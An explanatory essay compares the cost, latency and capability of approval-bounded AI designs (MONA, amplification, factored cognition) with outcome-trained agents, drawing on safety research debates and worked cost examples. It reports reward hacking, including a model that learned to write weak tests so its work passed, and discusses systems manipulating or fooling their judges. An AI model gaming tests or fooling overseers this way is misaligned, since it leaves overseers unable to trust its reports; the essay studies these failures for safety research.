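# The cost and performance of AI systems built from approved steps, compared with agents trained on outcomes

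## The two designs and how their costs are compared

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a search, editing a file or sending a message, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Developers usually build agents on large language models and teach them long tasks by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a scoring procedure rewards each one, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. Some AI safety researchers are wary of rewarding a system only for the outcome of a long task, and have proposed building capable systems from short steps, each of which an overseer judges sensible before anyone sees where it leads. Such a system might be slower, more expensive or less able than an ordinary agent, and a developer under pressure might then decide not to use it. The size of this disadvantage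 depends on what is compared, because the proposals differ from ordinary agents in more than one way, and because the disadvantage can be higher spending, longer waits or worse results.

### Outcome training, myopic training and approval

Suppose a company runs a billing program of two million lines, and every few weeks the program charges a customer twice. An agent sent to fix it might read the complaint, search the logs, open a dozen files, pick a likely cause, write a patch and run the program's tests. To make an outcome-trained agent, the developer lets a model attempt thousands of jobs like this one and rewards the attempts that end well, for instance with every test passing. The final reward also reinforces the actions that led to it. If attempts that began with a log search tended to succeed, training makes log searches more frequent, even when they come forty actions before the result,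 and nobody has to understand why they helped.

Let r₁, r₂, r₃, … be the rewards that follow successive actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximises the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count towards an early action. Myopic training sets γ to 0, so each action is reinforced only by its immediate reward. On the billing fault, if the only reward were for passing tests, myopic training would teach the model to make a good last move but give it no guidance about the forty moves before.

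In the safety proposals, that guidance comes from approval, which is an overseer's judgement of how good an action is, made before seeing its consequences. The overseer may be a person, another AI system or a person working with one. An overseer who reads a proposal to search the logs for repeated invoice numbers can give it a high mark without waiting for the results. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, which rewards each step by its immediate reward plus the overseer's forecast of its usefulness. Myopic training therefore need not produce a short-sighted system, since the overseer can consider any later effects they are able to foresee. The overseer must give the marks before seeing the outcome, because if they let the whole repair run in the real program and based the marks on the final test score,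 the result would be ordinary reinforcement learning again, as Farquhar and colleagues point out.

This restriction is meant to prevent reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on the reward but is not what the designer wanted. An agent rewarded for passing tests may find it easier to write weak tests than good code. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did learn to write weak tests for itself. Under myopic training, early actions that make later cheating possible receive no reward unless the overseer happens to approve of them.

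The overseer does not have to be very wise for this to work. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* describes an agent that picks the action *a* with the highest V(*a*), the extent to which its operator would think *a* a good action on reflection. Its example is a choice between two closed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. The operator can rate the choice properly without finding out where the diamond is, by working out which box is more likely to hold it, given what the AI system knows and the time it has to think. Likewise, if the double charge could come from the routine that resends failed payments or the one that converts currencies, the overseer only has to judge which is the better place to look first. The overseer still has to know whatever the agent knows, which may be a lot after the agent has read a dozen files.

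Approval and outcome are the ends of a scale. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, described the scale to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, using the example of an AI system that writes emails for him. He could judge an email as written, wait for his friend's reply and judge it in light of the whole thread, or look back after three years and ask how much the system's decisions had helped the friendship. Waiting makes judging easier because more of the results are known, but it also gives the system more room to manipulate the signs by which he judges. Ought (2022), a non-profit research organisation, gives a case from the middle of the scale, in which a system imitates decisions that people chose in advance on their merits, but uses an opaque predictor of long-run results to pick among options that looked about equally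 good. In the billing case, a reviewer might find three patches acceptable, and a predictor trained on which past patches engineers later withdrew would choose one. An approval-bounded design is one in which all of the system's actions are selected by approval, in training or in use, and not by observed long-run outcomes. Strictly speaking, this system no longer qualifies, because outcomes decide the small choice that remains.

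### Amplification, distillation and HCH

The discussion so far has covered a single agent that does the whole repair. A coordinator could instead split the work into small questions and send each to a model in a separate call, with no context from the other calls. It might ask which parts of the program can create an invoice, whether a given function checks for an existing invoice before making a new one, and what happens to a payment request when the connection drops halfway. The coordinator then combines the answers, perhaps asks more questions, and produces a patch.

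Amplification uses this arrangement to answer a hard question by having an overseer or coordinator ask a model many smaller ones. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) combines amplification with distillation, in which a developer trains one fast model to reproduce what the slower amplified system does. If M is the model and Amp(M) is a human who answers with M's help, distillation trains M to give immediately the answers that Amp(M) reaches by consulting M. The human then has a better assistant, and the cycle can repeat.

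Amplification uses no outside score. Christiano and colleagues stress that the idea of a good answer is present only in how the human divides a question and combines the replies. Amplification therefore belongs on the approval side, even when the model only imitates and nobody grades its answers. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) treats imitative amplification and approval-based amplification as separate proposals. The difference affects how fast a model learns, but in both, the standard is what the human with assistants would say, regardless of what happens in the world afterwards.

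If the cycle ran forever with perfect imitation, M would converge on what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers questions with the help of other humans, each of whom can consult further humans in the same way, in an unlimited tree. Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time, so HCH is an idealisation that serves as a theoretical ceiling for amplification. On the billing fault, the method could at best do as well as an enormous organisation of people in which each person saw one small question and nobody read the whole program.

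### Two choices that are easy to confuse

A developer who moves from an ordinary coding agent to amplification changes two things at once. The system does the work in many short calls instead of a single long run, and training selects for approval instead of results. A developer could make either change without the other.

| | Training on outcomes | Training on approval |
|---|---|---|
| **One long agent** | One model does the whole repair, and the developer rewards it when the tests pass | One model does the whole repair, and an overseer marks each action before seeing its results, as in Farquhar and colleagues' MONA |
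| **Many short calls** | A coordinator hands out narrow jobs, such as locating the faulty module, to models that each learned their job from results | A coordinator puts small questions to a model that learned to answer as a human with assistants would, as in amplification |

Discussions of safety often overlook systems that combine many calls with outcome training, although Eric Drexler is a well-known advocate of them. His proposal for "comprehensive AI services" describes advanced AI as a collection of specialised services rather than one general agent. Ought places this proposal between the two poles because each service has a clearly defined role in the larger system but is outcome-based within that role.

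Commercial systems in which several models work together can look much like amplification even when the models were trained on outcomes. Suppose a coding product has a lead model that divides a repair among ten helpers, and the developer trained all of them on whether their tasks succeeded. A large bill for this product doesn't show that approved steps are expensive. The bill is high because the work is divided, so each helper has to read its way into the program, some read the same files, and the lead has to read the helpers' reports. It includes no wages for overseers, and no losses from overseers rejecting sensible actions or from models failing to learn clever methods because nobody could see the point of them. If the product repairs faults very well, this shows that the work can be divided among outcome-trained helpers. It doesn't show that approved steps work well, because the helpers'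 skill may include habits that no overseer would have approved.

Some invented figures show how division and approval combine. Suppose a repair costs $2 with one long outcome-trained agent, $8 with many calls to outcome-trained models, and $12 with many calls to approval-trained models. Moving from the ordinary agent to the approved system multiplies the cost by six, with division accounting for a factor of four and approval for a factor of 1.5. Now suppose that one long approval-trained agent would cost $5. If approval is added first, it multiplies the cost by 2.5, and division then multiplies it by 2.4. The total is still a factor of six, but approval accounts for more of it. One possible reason is that short, separate questions are easier to judge than moves deep inside a long run, so approval adds proportionally less to the cost once the work is divided. A single figure for "the cost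 of approval" therefore means little unless one knows how the work was organised.

A system can also be in one row during training and another in use. In amplification with distillation, the many calls produce training data, and the customer may get a single model that answers directly. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as something the developer discards when training ends.

### Approval in training and approval in use

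The timing of the overseer's judgment is similarly ambiguous. With approval in training, the overseer judges actions while the model is learning, and the finished model then works alone. With approval in use, the finished system waits for the overseer's decision before each action, or each important one.

The two designs differ in speed. If a repair takes 200 actions and a human reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, approval in use adds 100 minutes to every repair. Approval in training adds no time to the repair, however slow the overseer was. Farquhar and colleagues emphasize that an approval signal for training could come from a prediction market, a tournament or an entire research project, all of which would be too slow for live operation. In his conversation with Filan, Christiano also preferred to put this step in training. He would want to use a model's answers that people can understand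 to make a reward for training another system, rather than as instructions for a person to carry out, partly because the result might otherwise be much slower than the unaligned system.

Approval in training and approval in use also differ in their cost per repair, because training is a fixed cost. A hypothetical $2 million for overseers' time during training comes to $2 a repair if the model does a million repairs, and 20 cents if it does ten million. Approval in use at 5 cents an action costs $10 for each 200-action repair, however many repairs the system does. A developer can therefore afford a lot of expensive approval in training for a widely used system, but may be able to afford very little for one built for a single unusual project.

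The two arrangements, however, protect in different ways. Approval during use can block a particular bad action, while approval during training only shapes what the model tends to do. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method removes the incentive that training would otherwise give for multi-step cheating, but does not guarantee that the model never cheats. Putting a reviewer in front of an outcome-trained agent also does not make it an approval-bounded design. The reviewer chooses among proposals that the agent learned to make by finding out what earns reward, and some of the things that earn reward may not be visible to the reviewer.

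### The alignment tax

This handicap is usually called the alignment tax, meaning the extra cost, delay or lost performance of the safer system relative to the best less safe alternative. In *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, markovial warns that the tax includes developers' time, computing power and weaker performance as well as money. In the best case there is no tax, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance taxes, which are losses of ability against an unaligned baseline, from development taxes, such as researchers' time and payment for human feedback, and time-to-deployment taxes, the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* similarly separates performance, cost and date. It estimates that value learning, the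 attempt to train state-of-the-art systems to have human values, would be very competitive on performance and fairly competitive on cost, but would probably arrive late because it is hard to get right.

These lists cover the kinds of thing to count. Measuring the tax also requires holding something fixed, and the two natural choices are performance and budget. At equal performance, the tax is the extra amount the safer system must spend to match the alternative. At equal budget, it is how much worse the safer system performs.

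The difference between two systems can look small when they are compared at equal budget and large when they are compared at equal performance. Suppose the ordinary agent fixes 60 faults in 100 when the budget is $2 a fault, 65 at $4 and 70 at $8, while the approval-bounded system fixes 55, 60 and 65 at those budgets. The approval-bounded system then fixes five fewer faults in 100 for the same budget, but needs twice the budget to fix the same number. Both figures are correct, and the second looks much larger because extra money buys so little extra success. If the approval-bounded system levelled off at 65, no budget would be enough for anyone who needed 70, though at $8 a fault the system would still fix only five fewer faults in 100 than the ordinary agent.

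Any such number also depends on the choice of comparison and the measure of success. The tax is defined relative to "the best less safe alternative", so a comparison with last year's agent or an untrained model will make it look smaller than it is. The score that developers observe during training overstates the performance of any agent that has learned to game it. In the MONA coding experiment, the approval-trained model scored lower than the other model on the training reward but did better on high-quality tests not used to train either model, so calculating the tax from the reward would have given it the wrong sign.

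### Training competitiveness and performance competitiveness

Hubinger asks whether a developer could actually carry out a safety proposal, and he divides this into two questions. A proposal has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals, or a group of such teams, could use the training method without losing its entire lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system can do the work people want from advanced AI, such as filling particular economic roles. He requires competitiveness as well as safety because a proposal to do nothing would be perfectly safe but would leave the world's situation unchanged.

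In the billing case, a year of collecting overseers' judgements would count against training competitiveness. A finished system that could not handle a program of two million lines would fail on performance competitiveness, and it seems fair to say the same of one that could handle it at twenty times the going price, since few customers would use it. Approval in training therefore mostly affects training competitiveness, while approval in use mostly affects performance competitiveness. The two partly overlap, because more training generally improves performance. They are still distinct because the developer pays for training once but pays to run the system every time, and because some methods stop improving however long the training goes on.

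The outcome-trained agent is not necessarily cheaper to train, either. Hubinger observes that reinforcement learning in complicated environments could be very expensive, especially when they involve the real world, because the model has to gather its own experience and learns little from each attempt. Imitating people's language may be much cheaper. In 2020 he guessed, without measurements, that imitative amplification would be competitive to train for highly cognitive work such as general decision-making, but not for tasks like fine motor control. By that guess, it would be competitive for fixing programs. But a computer can test programs automatically thousands of times, which removes much of the expense he expected from reinforcement learning.

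Christiano sets a stricter standard. Ideally, he wants an aligned system to be as efficient and capable as the best system anyone could build by any means. He would count a method as successful if the share of resources spent on alignment, in both building and running the system, shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. A fixed overhead of 30 per cent would fail this test, though it could pass Hubinger's if the leading developer was far enough ahead to absorb it.

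Christiano's main reason is that no developer can adopt an uncompetitive method alone. If safety reduces efficiency, then by default the most efficient systems will come from whoever is willing to run the greatest risk, and only agreement or regulation that binds everyone can prevent this. He accepts that society would give up some efficiency for safety, but he worries that each further loss makes agreement harder to reach, especially between countries. He also argues that it is fairly easy to see that a proposal is less than fully competitive (because it forbids some useful technique, say) but very hard to foresee how far short it will fall, so a researcher who accepts a moderate loss may be accepting a huge one without knowing it. This supports holding research to a high standard, but it does not establish that a method that costs 30 per cent more would be useless. Christiano himself has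 allowed that aligned systems which fail to make full use of the available techniques might still help people in important ways.

### The price of a success

Developers and customers often choose between a cheap, unreliable system and an expensive, reliable one, and seldom between systems with equal performance or equal budgets. They want to know how much a finished repair will cost. Suppose, again with invented figures, that system A costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time, and system B costs $6 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time.

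If a failed try does no harm and the company can try again, the expected cost of a success, E, satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, where c is the price of a try and p is the chance that it succeeds. The company pays for one try, and with probability 1 − p it has to start again. Solving gives E = c/p. A's expected cost per success is 2/0.5, or $4, which is less than B's 6/0.9, or about $6.67, even though A fails half the time.

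A failure can also do damage, such as when a bad patch charges a few more customers twice before anybody notices. If each failure does d dollars of damage, the equation becomes E = c + (1 − p)(d + E), so E = (c + (1 − p)d)/p. When d is $5, a success costs (2 + 2.50)/0.5 = $9 with A and (6 + 0.50)/0.9, or about $7.22, with B. B is now cheaper, although neither system's price per attempt or success rate has changed. The two break even at $3 of damage per failure, where a success costs $7 with either.

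These calculations assume that the company can learn for free whether a try has worked. If an engineer has to inspect every patch, the inspection adds to the cost of each try, and B again becomes the better choice once an inspection costs more than $3. The calculations also assume that each try's chance of success is independent of earlier tries. If A can fix half of all faults but never the other half, running it again after a failure achieves nothing. A company that gave each fault one try would still pay $4 per success on average, but half its faults would remain, and no further spending on A would fix them.

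The approval-bounded system might not be the one that succeeds 90% of the time. It might cost more and succeed no more often, and then it would be worth using only if its failures did less harm. Suppose both systems succeed half the time, and each try costs $2 with the outcome-trained system and $6 with the approval-bounded one. There is then one failure per success on average, so a success costs $4 plus the damage from one failure with the outcome-trained system, and $12 plus the damage from one failure with the approval-bounded system. The approval-bounded system is worth buying only if its failures each do at least $8 less harm. The harm from a patch that plainly does not work and the harm from one that passes the tests without working may easily differ by more than that.

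The company's choice also depends on who bears the damage. If the company bears the $5 loss in the earlier example, it will prefer B. If customers bear the loss and can't recover it, the company still compares $4 with $6.67 and buys A, even though B is cheaper once everyone's losses are counted.

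## Whether hard tasks can be divided into parts that can each be approved

A system made of many short calls may be unable to finish a task, however much is spent on it. Each call may answer its small question correctly without the answers ever combining into a working patch, and spending more then only produces more such answers. Anyone who compares the cost of such a system with that of an ordinary agent is therefore assuming that the task can be divided.

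### The factored cognition hypothesis

Researchers call this assumption the factored cognition hypothesis. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, gives a loose version of it, in which a group can solve a complex cognitive task by repeatedly splitting it into smaller parts until each part is self-contained and easier than the original task. A part is self-contained if a worker can solve it without knowing anything about the wider task. For example, someone helping with a hard physics problem would not need to see the problem or even know that it was about physics. Ordinary division of labour is much less strict, since the engineer who designs a car's battery knows that it is going into a car.

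The parts also have to be interpretable so that an overseer can approve them. In the double-charge example, the question "Does this function look for an existing invoice before it makes a new one?" meets both conditions, because a programmer can answer it from the function alone and another programmer can check the answer. The question "Is this where the fault lies?" meets neither condition until the coordinator adds what the system has already learned about the fault.

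A single long-running agent trained on approval, as in MONA, does not need its task to be divided into parts. But once its actions become too complicated for one person to judge, the overseer has to split the question of how good an action is and send the pieces to assistants. The method then depends on whether that question can be divided.

Ought's *Factored Cognition* argues for the hypothesis with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer, a person can answer many questions, but probably not one about supersymmetry if they have never heard of that field of physics. Suppose they may also delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, and each copy also has 15 minutes and may delegate to 100 more. One level of copies gives 101 people and about 25 hours of thought. Two levels give 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours, and three levels give over a million people and about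 126 years of full-time work, although nobody has thought for longer than 15 minutes. HCH is the same arrangement with no limit on the number of levels.

Some decisions clearly suit such a tree. A person choosing where to live might consider hundreds of cities, dozens of neighbourhoods in each, and a dozen features of each neighbourhood. One copy could look up the rents in one neighbourhood, another could combine all the reports on it, and others could compare neighbourhoods in pairs until only one was left. A more general argument is that one person's long thinking already consists of short stretches joined by memory and notes. Goldhaber compares returning to a project after a week to a relay between his past and present selves. If good notes are enough for him to resume the work, they might also be enough for a different worker to continue it.

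Supporters only have to show that a large team of non-experts can match an expert, not that the tree equals one person thinking for 10,000 years. They accept the short working times because a developer can collect training data by recording thousands of people working for ten minutes each, but can't record thousands of careers.

### Ought's experiments with people

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested whether people could hand over work in this way. Programmers took turns on puzzles from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that require both an insight and a working program. The first programmer received a puzzle and wrote notes and code for ten minutes. A new programmer who had seen none of this then took over for another ten minutes, and so on until someone computed the right answer. A programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes.

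The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in 48 hours of total work, or 12 hours per solution. But each puzzle got only 72 minutes of work on average, and only 25 had chains of more than five people. Many chains stopped at a point when a lone player might not have finished either, so four in 40 doesn't show how often a relay would succeed with plenty of time. Goldhaber and Evans made no rigorous comparison with solo work, so they conclude only that relay with inexperienced players is probably less efficient on these puzzles.

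The longest chain had 41 players and took almost seven hours of work. It probably failed because of a single wrong line of code that no player could find in a ten-minute turn. On one puzzle, players quickly built on each other's work and got the answer. One player recalls sometimes opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading it. The same player made the most progress when there was a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

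If catching up takes each player's whole turn, a relay will never finish the job, however many players it has. Suppose a job takes 40 minutes for someone who already understands it, and each new player needs eight minutes to catch up. With ten-minute turns, each player contributes two minutes, so the job takes 20 players and 200 minutes. With 30-minute turns, each contributes 22 minutes, and two players are enough. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who is fairly hopeful about dividing work, predicted before anyone had played that a hard puzzle would take a relay more than 50 times as long as it took him. He has said that half-hour turns would have made him considerably more optimistic.

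Ought's later experiments gave each person one piece of a tree instead of a turn in a chain. Ought (2020) wrote short structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews for *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Each participant saw a single step, without the review or the other steps, and judged whether it was plausible. Judgements of the main claim alone were no better than chance, which is unsurprising because the judges could not read the review. With one or two levels of argument beneath the claim, the combined judgements were better than chance across a range of settings.

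This is modest evidence that people can catch a bad argument when each of them sees only a fragment of it. Ought calls the analysis exploratory and acknowledges methodological limitations. The participants received arguments that were already divided, so the experiment did not test whether they could divide the arguments themselves. Success on short arguments also does not guarantee success on long ones. If a judge wrongly rejects a sound step 5% of the time, and an argument fails when any step is rejected, a sound argument of three steps is accepted about 86% of the time and one of 30 steps about 21%. Repeating the judgements would help but would take more work.

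Both experiments are now part of the subject's history because their workers were people. By 2022 Ought was publishing tools for writing programs that combine many language-model calls. A language model reads ten pages in seconds, which mostly removes the delay that ruined many relay turns, although the developer still pays for the reading. The players also had to leave the next worker a job that made sense by itself, and faster reading does not solve that problem.

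### Knowledge that takes longer to learn than a worker has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk, put a harder case to Christiano in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagines clever workers who each live for one day, starting with a knowledge of arithmetic and able to understand no more than algebra by evening. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses information about how slopes change without computing the full table of second derivatives. He chose this method because he could think of no everyday metaphor that would let someone use it without knowing calculus, whereas "acceleration" gives a layperson some understanding of a second derivative. A worker who needs a month to learn calculus would not live long enough to help.

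The system might still succeed if the workers followed rules they did not understand, like clerks carrying out a computer program by hand. Yudkowsky accepts that such a system could be very capable. He objects that the workers' good intentions would then have no effect on what it did, because none of them would know whether the method was serving a good or bad purpose. This objection applies to approval as much as to division, since a clerk who confirms that a colleague copied a symbol correctly has approved only the copying.

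Christiano replied that he does not argue that a system must be safe because its parts are. He thinks dangerous behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation, and he hopes to make weak workers more capable by combining them without introducing those kinds. He agreed that amplification can do no better than a human who thinks for as long as they like, but he expects even people with little time to reach good enough answers eventually. Yudkowsky doubts this can be taken for granted. He imagines a Go-playing network whose moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Repeatedly training a new network to imitate the longer run will not get past that point, because the procedure has no outside score for judging moves. Christiano thought they disagreed about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and wanted to settle the question with experiments on simple tasks where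 their predictions differed.

The example is dated, since Yudkowsky noted even in 2018 that nobody used Hessian-free optimisation any more, and a language model trained on textbooks can use calculus from the start of every call. His challenge now applies mainly to knowledge that a project creates during the work. Suppose that in its third month a research project develops a concept that takes two weeks to master. A short call can use the concept only if the coordinator can explain it in the space available or the developer retrains the model on the project's results. Otherwise, only long-running workers can use it.

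### Insight and the choice of question

Christiano had raised much the same worry in *Prize for probable problems* (2018), which offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. One way he said it might fail was that some important parts of thinking may be too big to learn safely from a human and also impossible to divide safely into smaller parts.

One commenter proposed creative insight as an example of a part that cannot be divided further. A person may suddenly see a solution after hours or years with a problem. Presumably the brain has been building ways of looking at the problem and using them to guide a search, but the person cannot observe this process and so cannot divide it into subquestions. A tree of subquestions could instead try every possible solution, but the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

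Christiano answered with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself and that also cannot search every line of play. It searches a few moves ahead and trains a network to predict the result of that search immediately. It then uses the network's predictions at the end of the next search, which in effect looks further ahead. Amplification could repeat the same cycle, so he believes it could acquire any creativity that reinforcement learning can.

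Other commenters tested this on a toy problem in which the system searches for a string of 0s and 1s that passes some test. There are 1,024 strings of length 10 and about a million of length 20. In their example, the model has learned to solve length 10 quickly by using a shortcut for guessing the first digit. A coordinator facing length 11 can ask one copy for a solution that begins with 0 and another for one that begins with 1, but the shortcut doesn't help with either question, because each already fixes the first digit. A supporter suggested first asking how likely each half is to contain a solution, which the model can also learn to estimate. This speeds up the average search but not the worst case. A critic replied that it works only for shortcuts that take the form of such an estimate, and the supporter answered that a few general kinds of shortcut might be enough.

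I don't think that is settled, and even if the supporter is entirely right, the safety problem remains. Christiano says that the hard part is to carry out the search without introducing harmful optimisation. A system that generates thousands of ideas and keeps those its judges like best may end up keeping ideas that fool the judges. The critic went further and suggested that amplification could be safe if it broke tasks into small enough pieces, or could match the best systems if it did not, but could not do both. In the critic's example, a fluent translator has absorbed far more about two languages than they can put into words, so a team that translates phrase by phrase with explicit rules will do worse. Christiano treats learning from such human skill as a separate problem, because he is trying to match particular training methods, chiefly reinforcement learning, rather than every source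 of ability. That is a reasonable limit for a research project, but customers would still get a worse translation.

### Parts that depend on one another

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks ordinary companies had provided the evidence long before Ought ran its experiments. He calls HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expects it to have the failings of a real one even if everyone in it means well, because good coordination and clean boundaries between jobs are scarce. In his example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows how to write one. They want the same thing, but Wentworth would usually expect a much better contract from an owner who was also an expert in law.

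An engineer who shared this view described design teams of about ten people who constantly had to explain things to each other. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser was to change the algorithm, or to find out that everyone had misunderstood the customer's requirements. A worker assigned only the laser will not suggest changing the algorithm, and an overseer who sees only that task may well approve a sensible repair to the laser. The project will then turn out worse, even though neither of them made a mistake.

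Summarising a novel in pieces runs into the same difficulty. A developer can have a model summarise each chapter, then summarise groups of summaries until one page is left. Suppose the summary of chapter two omits a remark about a missing key because nothing in the chapter makes it seem important. When chapter 30 reveals that whoever took the key is the murderer, the remark is missing from the summaries used in later steps. A coordinator can send a new question about chapter two, but only if there is reason to suspect that something was left out.

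Wentworth's critics doubt that companies are a good guide. Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH for other reasons, pointed out that economists' theories of why organisations waste effort depend on members having different interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth replied that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people where nearly everyone wanted the company to succeed, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Shah argued that a tree of models has an advantage over any company because every position uses the same model, so a developer has to teach it an elaborate procedure for dividing tasks only once, while a company has to teach each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but said that if the whole approach relies on this advantage, proposals should make it central and researchers should be testing it on people now.

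Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about size. Shah noted that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model would approximate a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth replied that real bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. He worries that a persuasive but mistaken message could travel all the way up a large tree, because each worker passes on whatever they find most convincing. This is a serious concern for systems that rely on approval, since having a judge at every level does not stop a message that convinces all the judges. Wentworth said he would be a lot more optimistic if the workers could run experiments.

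His most general argument is that although assembly lines show that some work can be divided, a large project may fail because of one indispensable part that can't be. If a project has 50 such parts and each has an independent 98% chance of dividing well, the chance that all of them do is only about 36%. A developer could give the parts that don't divide well to workers that run for longer, so the hypothesis doesn't have to hold for every part at the same length of turn. But longer runs are harder to judge, and each exception gives up some of the oversight that dividing the work was meant to provide.

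### A contract and a chessboard

Checking a long contract for contradictions is a task that divides well. A contract with 300 clauses has 44,850 pairs of clauses. A worker can compare one pair using only those two clauses and the contract's definitions, and an overseer can confirm the answer from the same text. At one cent per comparison, checking every pair costs about $450.

Checking clauses in pairs can miss some contradictions. One clause may require delivery within 30 days of the order, another may forbid shipping before the buyer has inspected the goods, and a third may set the inspection at least 45 days after the order. Any two of these are compatible, but nobody can obey all three. There are about 4.5 million groups of three clauses, and checking them all would cost roughly $45,000. A coordinator who suspects that the dates conflict can instead ask 300 workers to list the deadlines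 in one clause each, then ask someone to compare the lists, for a few dollars. A coordinator who doesn't think of this can still find the contradiction by checking every group. Work is even easier to divide when a known rule determines every next step, which is why a system of narrow model calls could complete a Towers of Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves.

Finding the idea behind a new proof may offer no such fallback. An old puzzle shows the difficulty. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, the remaining 62 squares can't be covered with 31 dominoes that each cover two neighbouring squares. The same is true of any square board with an even number of squares on each side. A coordinator who wants to prove the general result might ask workers to try a board of side 4, then 6, then 8. Each worker would correctly report that no covering exists, and an overseer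 could properly approve every report, but the reports would never amount to a proof because there are infinitely many boards.

The proof uses the colours of the squares. Every domino covers one dark square and one light square, but opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves two more squares of one colour than of the other, and dominoes cannot cover them all. A coordinator could have found this by asking what all placements of a domino have in common, which is a standard question for mathematicians to try. In this way, what was once a sudden insight can become a routine subquestion. A really new proof may need a question that is not yet standard, and then the tree has to rely on the kind of learned search that Christiano and his critics were arguing about.

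Once someone has had the idea, checking it is easy and can be divided among workers, even though the discovery was not. One worker can confirm that a domino always covers both colours, another that opposite corners have the same colour, and a third that the numbers of squares of each colour can't come out equal, each without seeing the others' work. This suggests letting an outcome-trained model look for proofs and approving only the finished steps. That would not be an approval-bounded design, but this hardly matters for a proof, which is sound if its steps are valid, wherever it came from. A business plan, however, can be bad even if every step looks reasonable to the person who checks it.

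## Compute and waiting time when many calls replace one agent

Dividing a task usually means making more calls to a model, and every call costs money. The price depends on the total amount of work, but the waiting time depends on the longest chain of calls in which each has to wait for the one before. A data centre can run calls at the same time if they don't depend on each other's answers, so a system of many short calls can cost more than a single agent and still finish much sooner.

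### A tree of 937 calls

Suppose a coordinator splits a question into five subquestions, then splits each of those into five, and so on for four rounds. The coordinator splits 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 questions in total, and a model directly answers the 625 at the bottom. Each split question takes two calls, one to divide it and one to combine the answers, so the whole tree takes 2 × 156 + 625 = 937 calls. The longest chain of calls that must run one after another has only nine: four to divide, one to answer and four to combine.

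An ordinary agent might solve the same problem in 200 calls, each of which waits for the previous one to finish. It makes about a fifth as many calls as the tree, but the chain of calls that must run in sequence is 22 times as long. If each call takes ten seconds, the tree finishes in 90 seconds and the agent in about 33 minutes.

The time is 90 seconds only if all 625 bottom calls can run at once. If the developer can run only 50 at a time, the bottom level takes 13 rounds, and the 125 questions above it take three rounds to divide and three to combine. Each higher level takes one round to divide and one to combine. The total is 25 rounds, or 250 seconds, which is still an eighth of the agent's time.

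Slow calls delay the tree proportionally more than the agent. Suppose one call in 100 takes a minute instead of ten seconds. The agent will make about two of these slow calls and finish roughly 100 seconds late, a delay of 5%. The tree can't finish until every bottom answer has arrived. The chance that all 625 are quick is 0.99⁶²⁵, or about 0.2%, so the tree will almost always need at least 140 seconds instead of 90.

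The number of calls is also a poor guide to the price. Providers charge by the token, the word fragment that language models read and write. An agent usually keeps a history of its work, which the model rereads at every call. If each of the 200 calls adds 500 tokens, the last call reads 100,000 tokens and all 200 together read about 10 million. If each of the 937 calls in the tree reads 3,000 tokens, the tree reads about 2.8 million in total, less than a third as many as the agent.

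However, providers often give a large discount on text that the model processed in an earlier call. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, the agent's reading costs as much as about 1.1 million tokens at full price, and the tree's reading costs about two and a half times as much as the agent's. Which design is cheaper can therefore depend on the provider's discount.

### Steps that have to wait for one another

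Parallel calls save no time if each step depends on the one before. Tracing a double charge might mean following 200 records, each of which gives the number of the next. At ten seconds a record, this takes 2,000 seconds, however many models are available. If a coordinator gave each record to a fresh model and then made its own ten-second call to read each reply, the wait would double to 4,000 seconds.

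Most tasks mix calls that must run in sequence with calls that can run at any time. If 100 of the agent's 200 calls must run in sequence, the wait can't fall below 1,000 seconds. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. It applies to tools too, so if a program's tests take ten minutes and the repair needs five rounds of testing, the company will wait at least 50 minutes, however many models write the patches.

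A developer can sometimes shorten the wait by having the system do more work. Suppose a fault is equally likely to lie in any of five places. An agent that tries them in order will find it after three tries on average. A system that writes and tests a patch for each place at once makes five tries in the time of one, so it does two-thirds more work in a third of the time. This requires someone to list the five places in advance, which the person following the 200 records could not have done.

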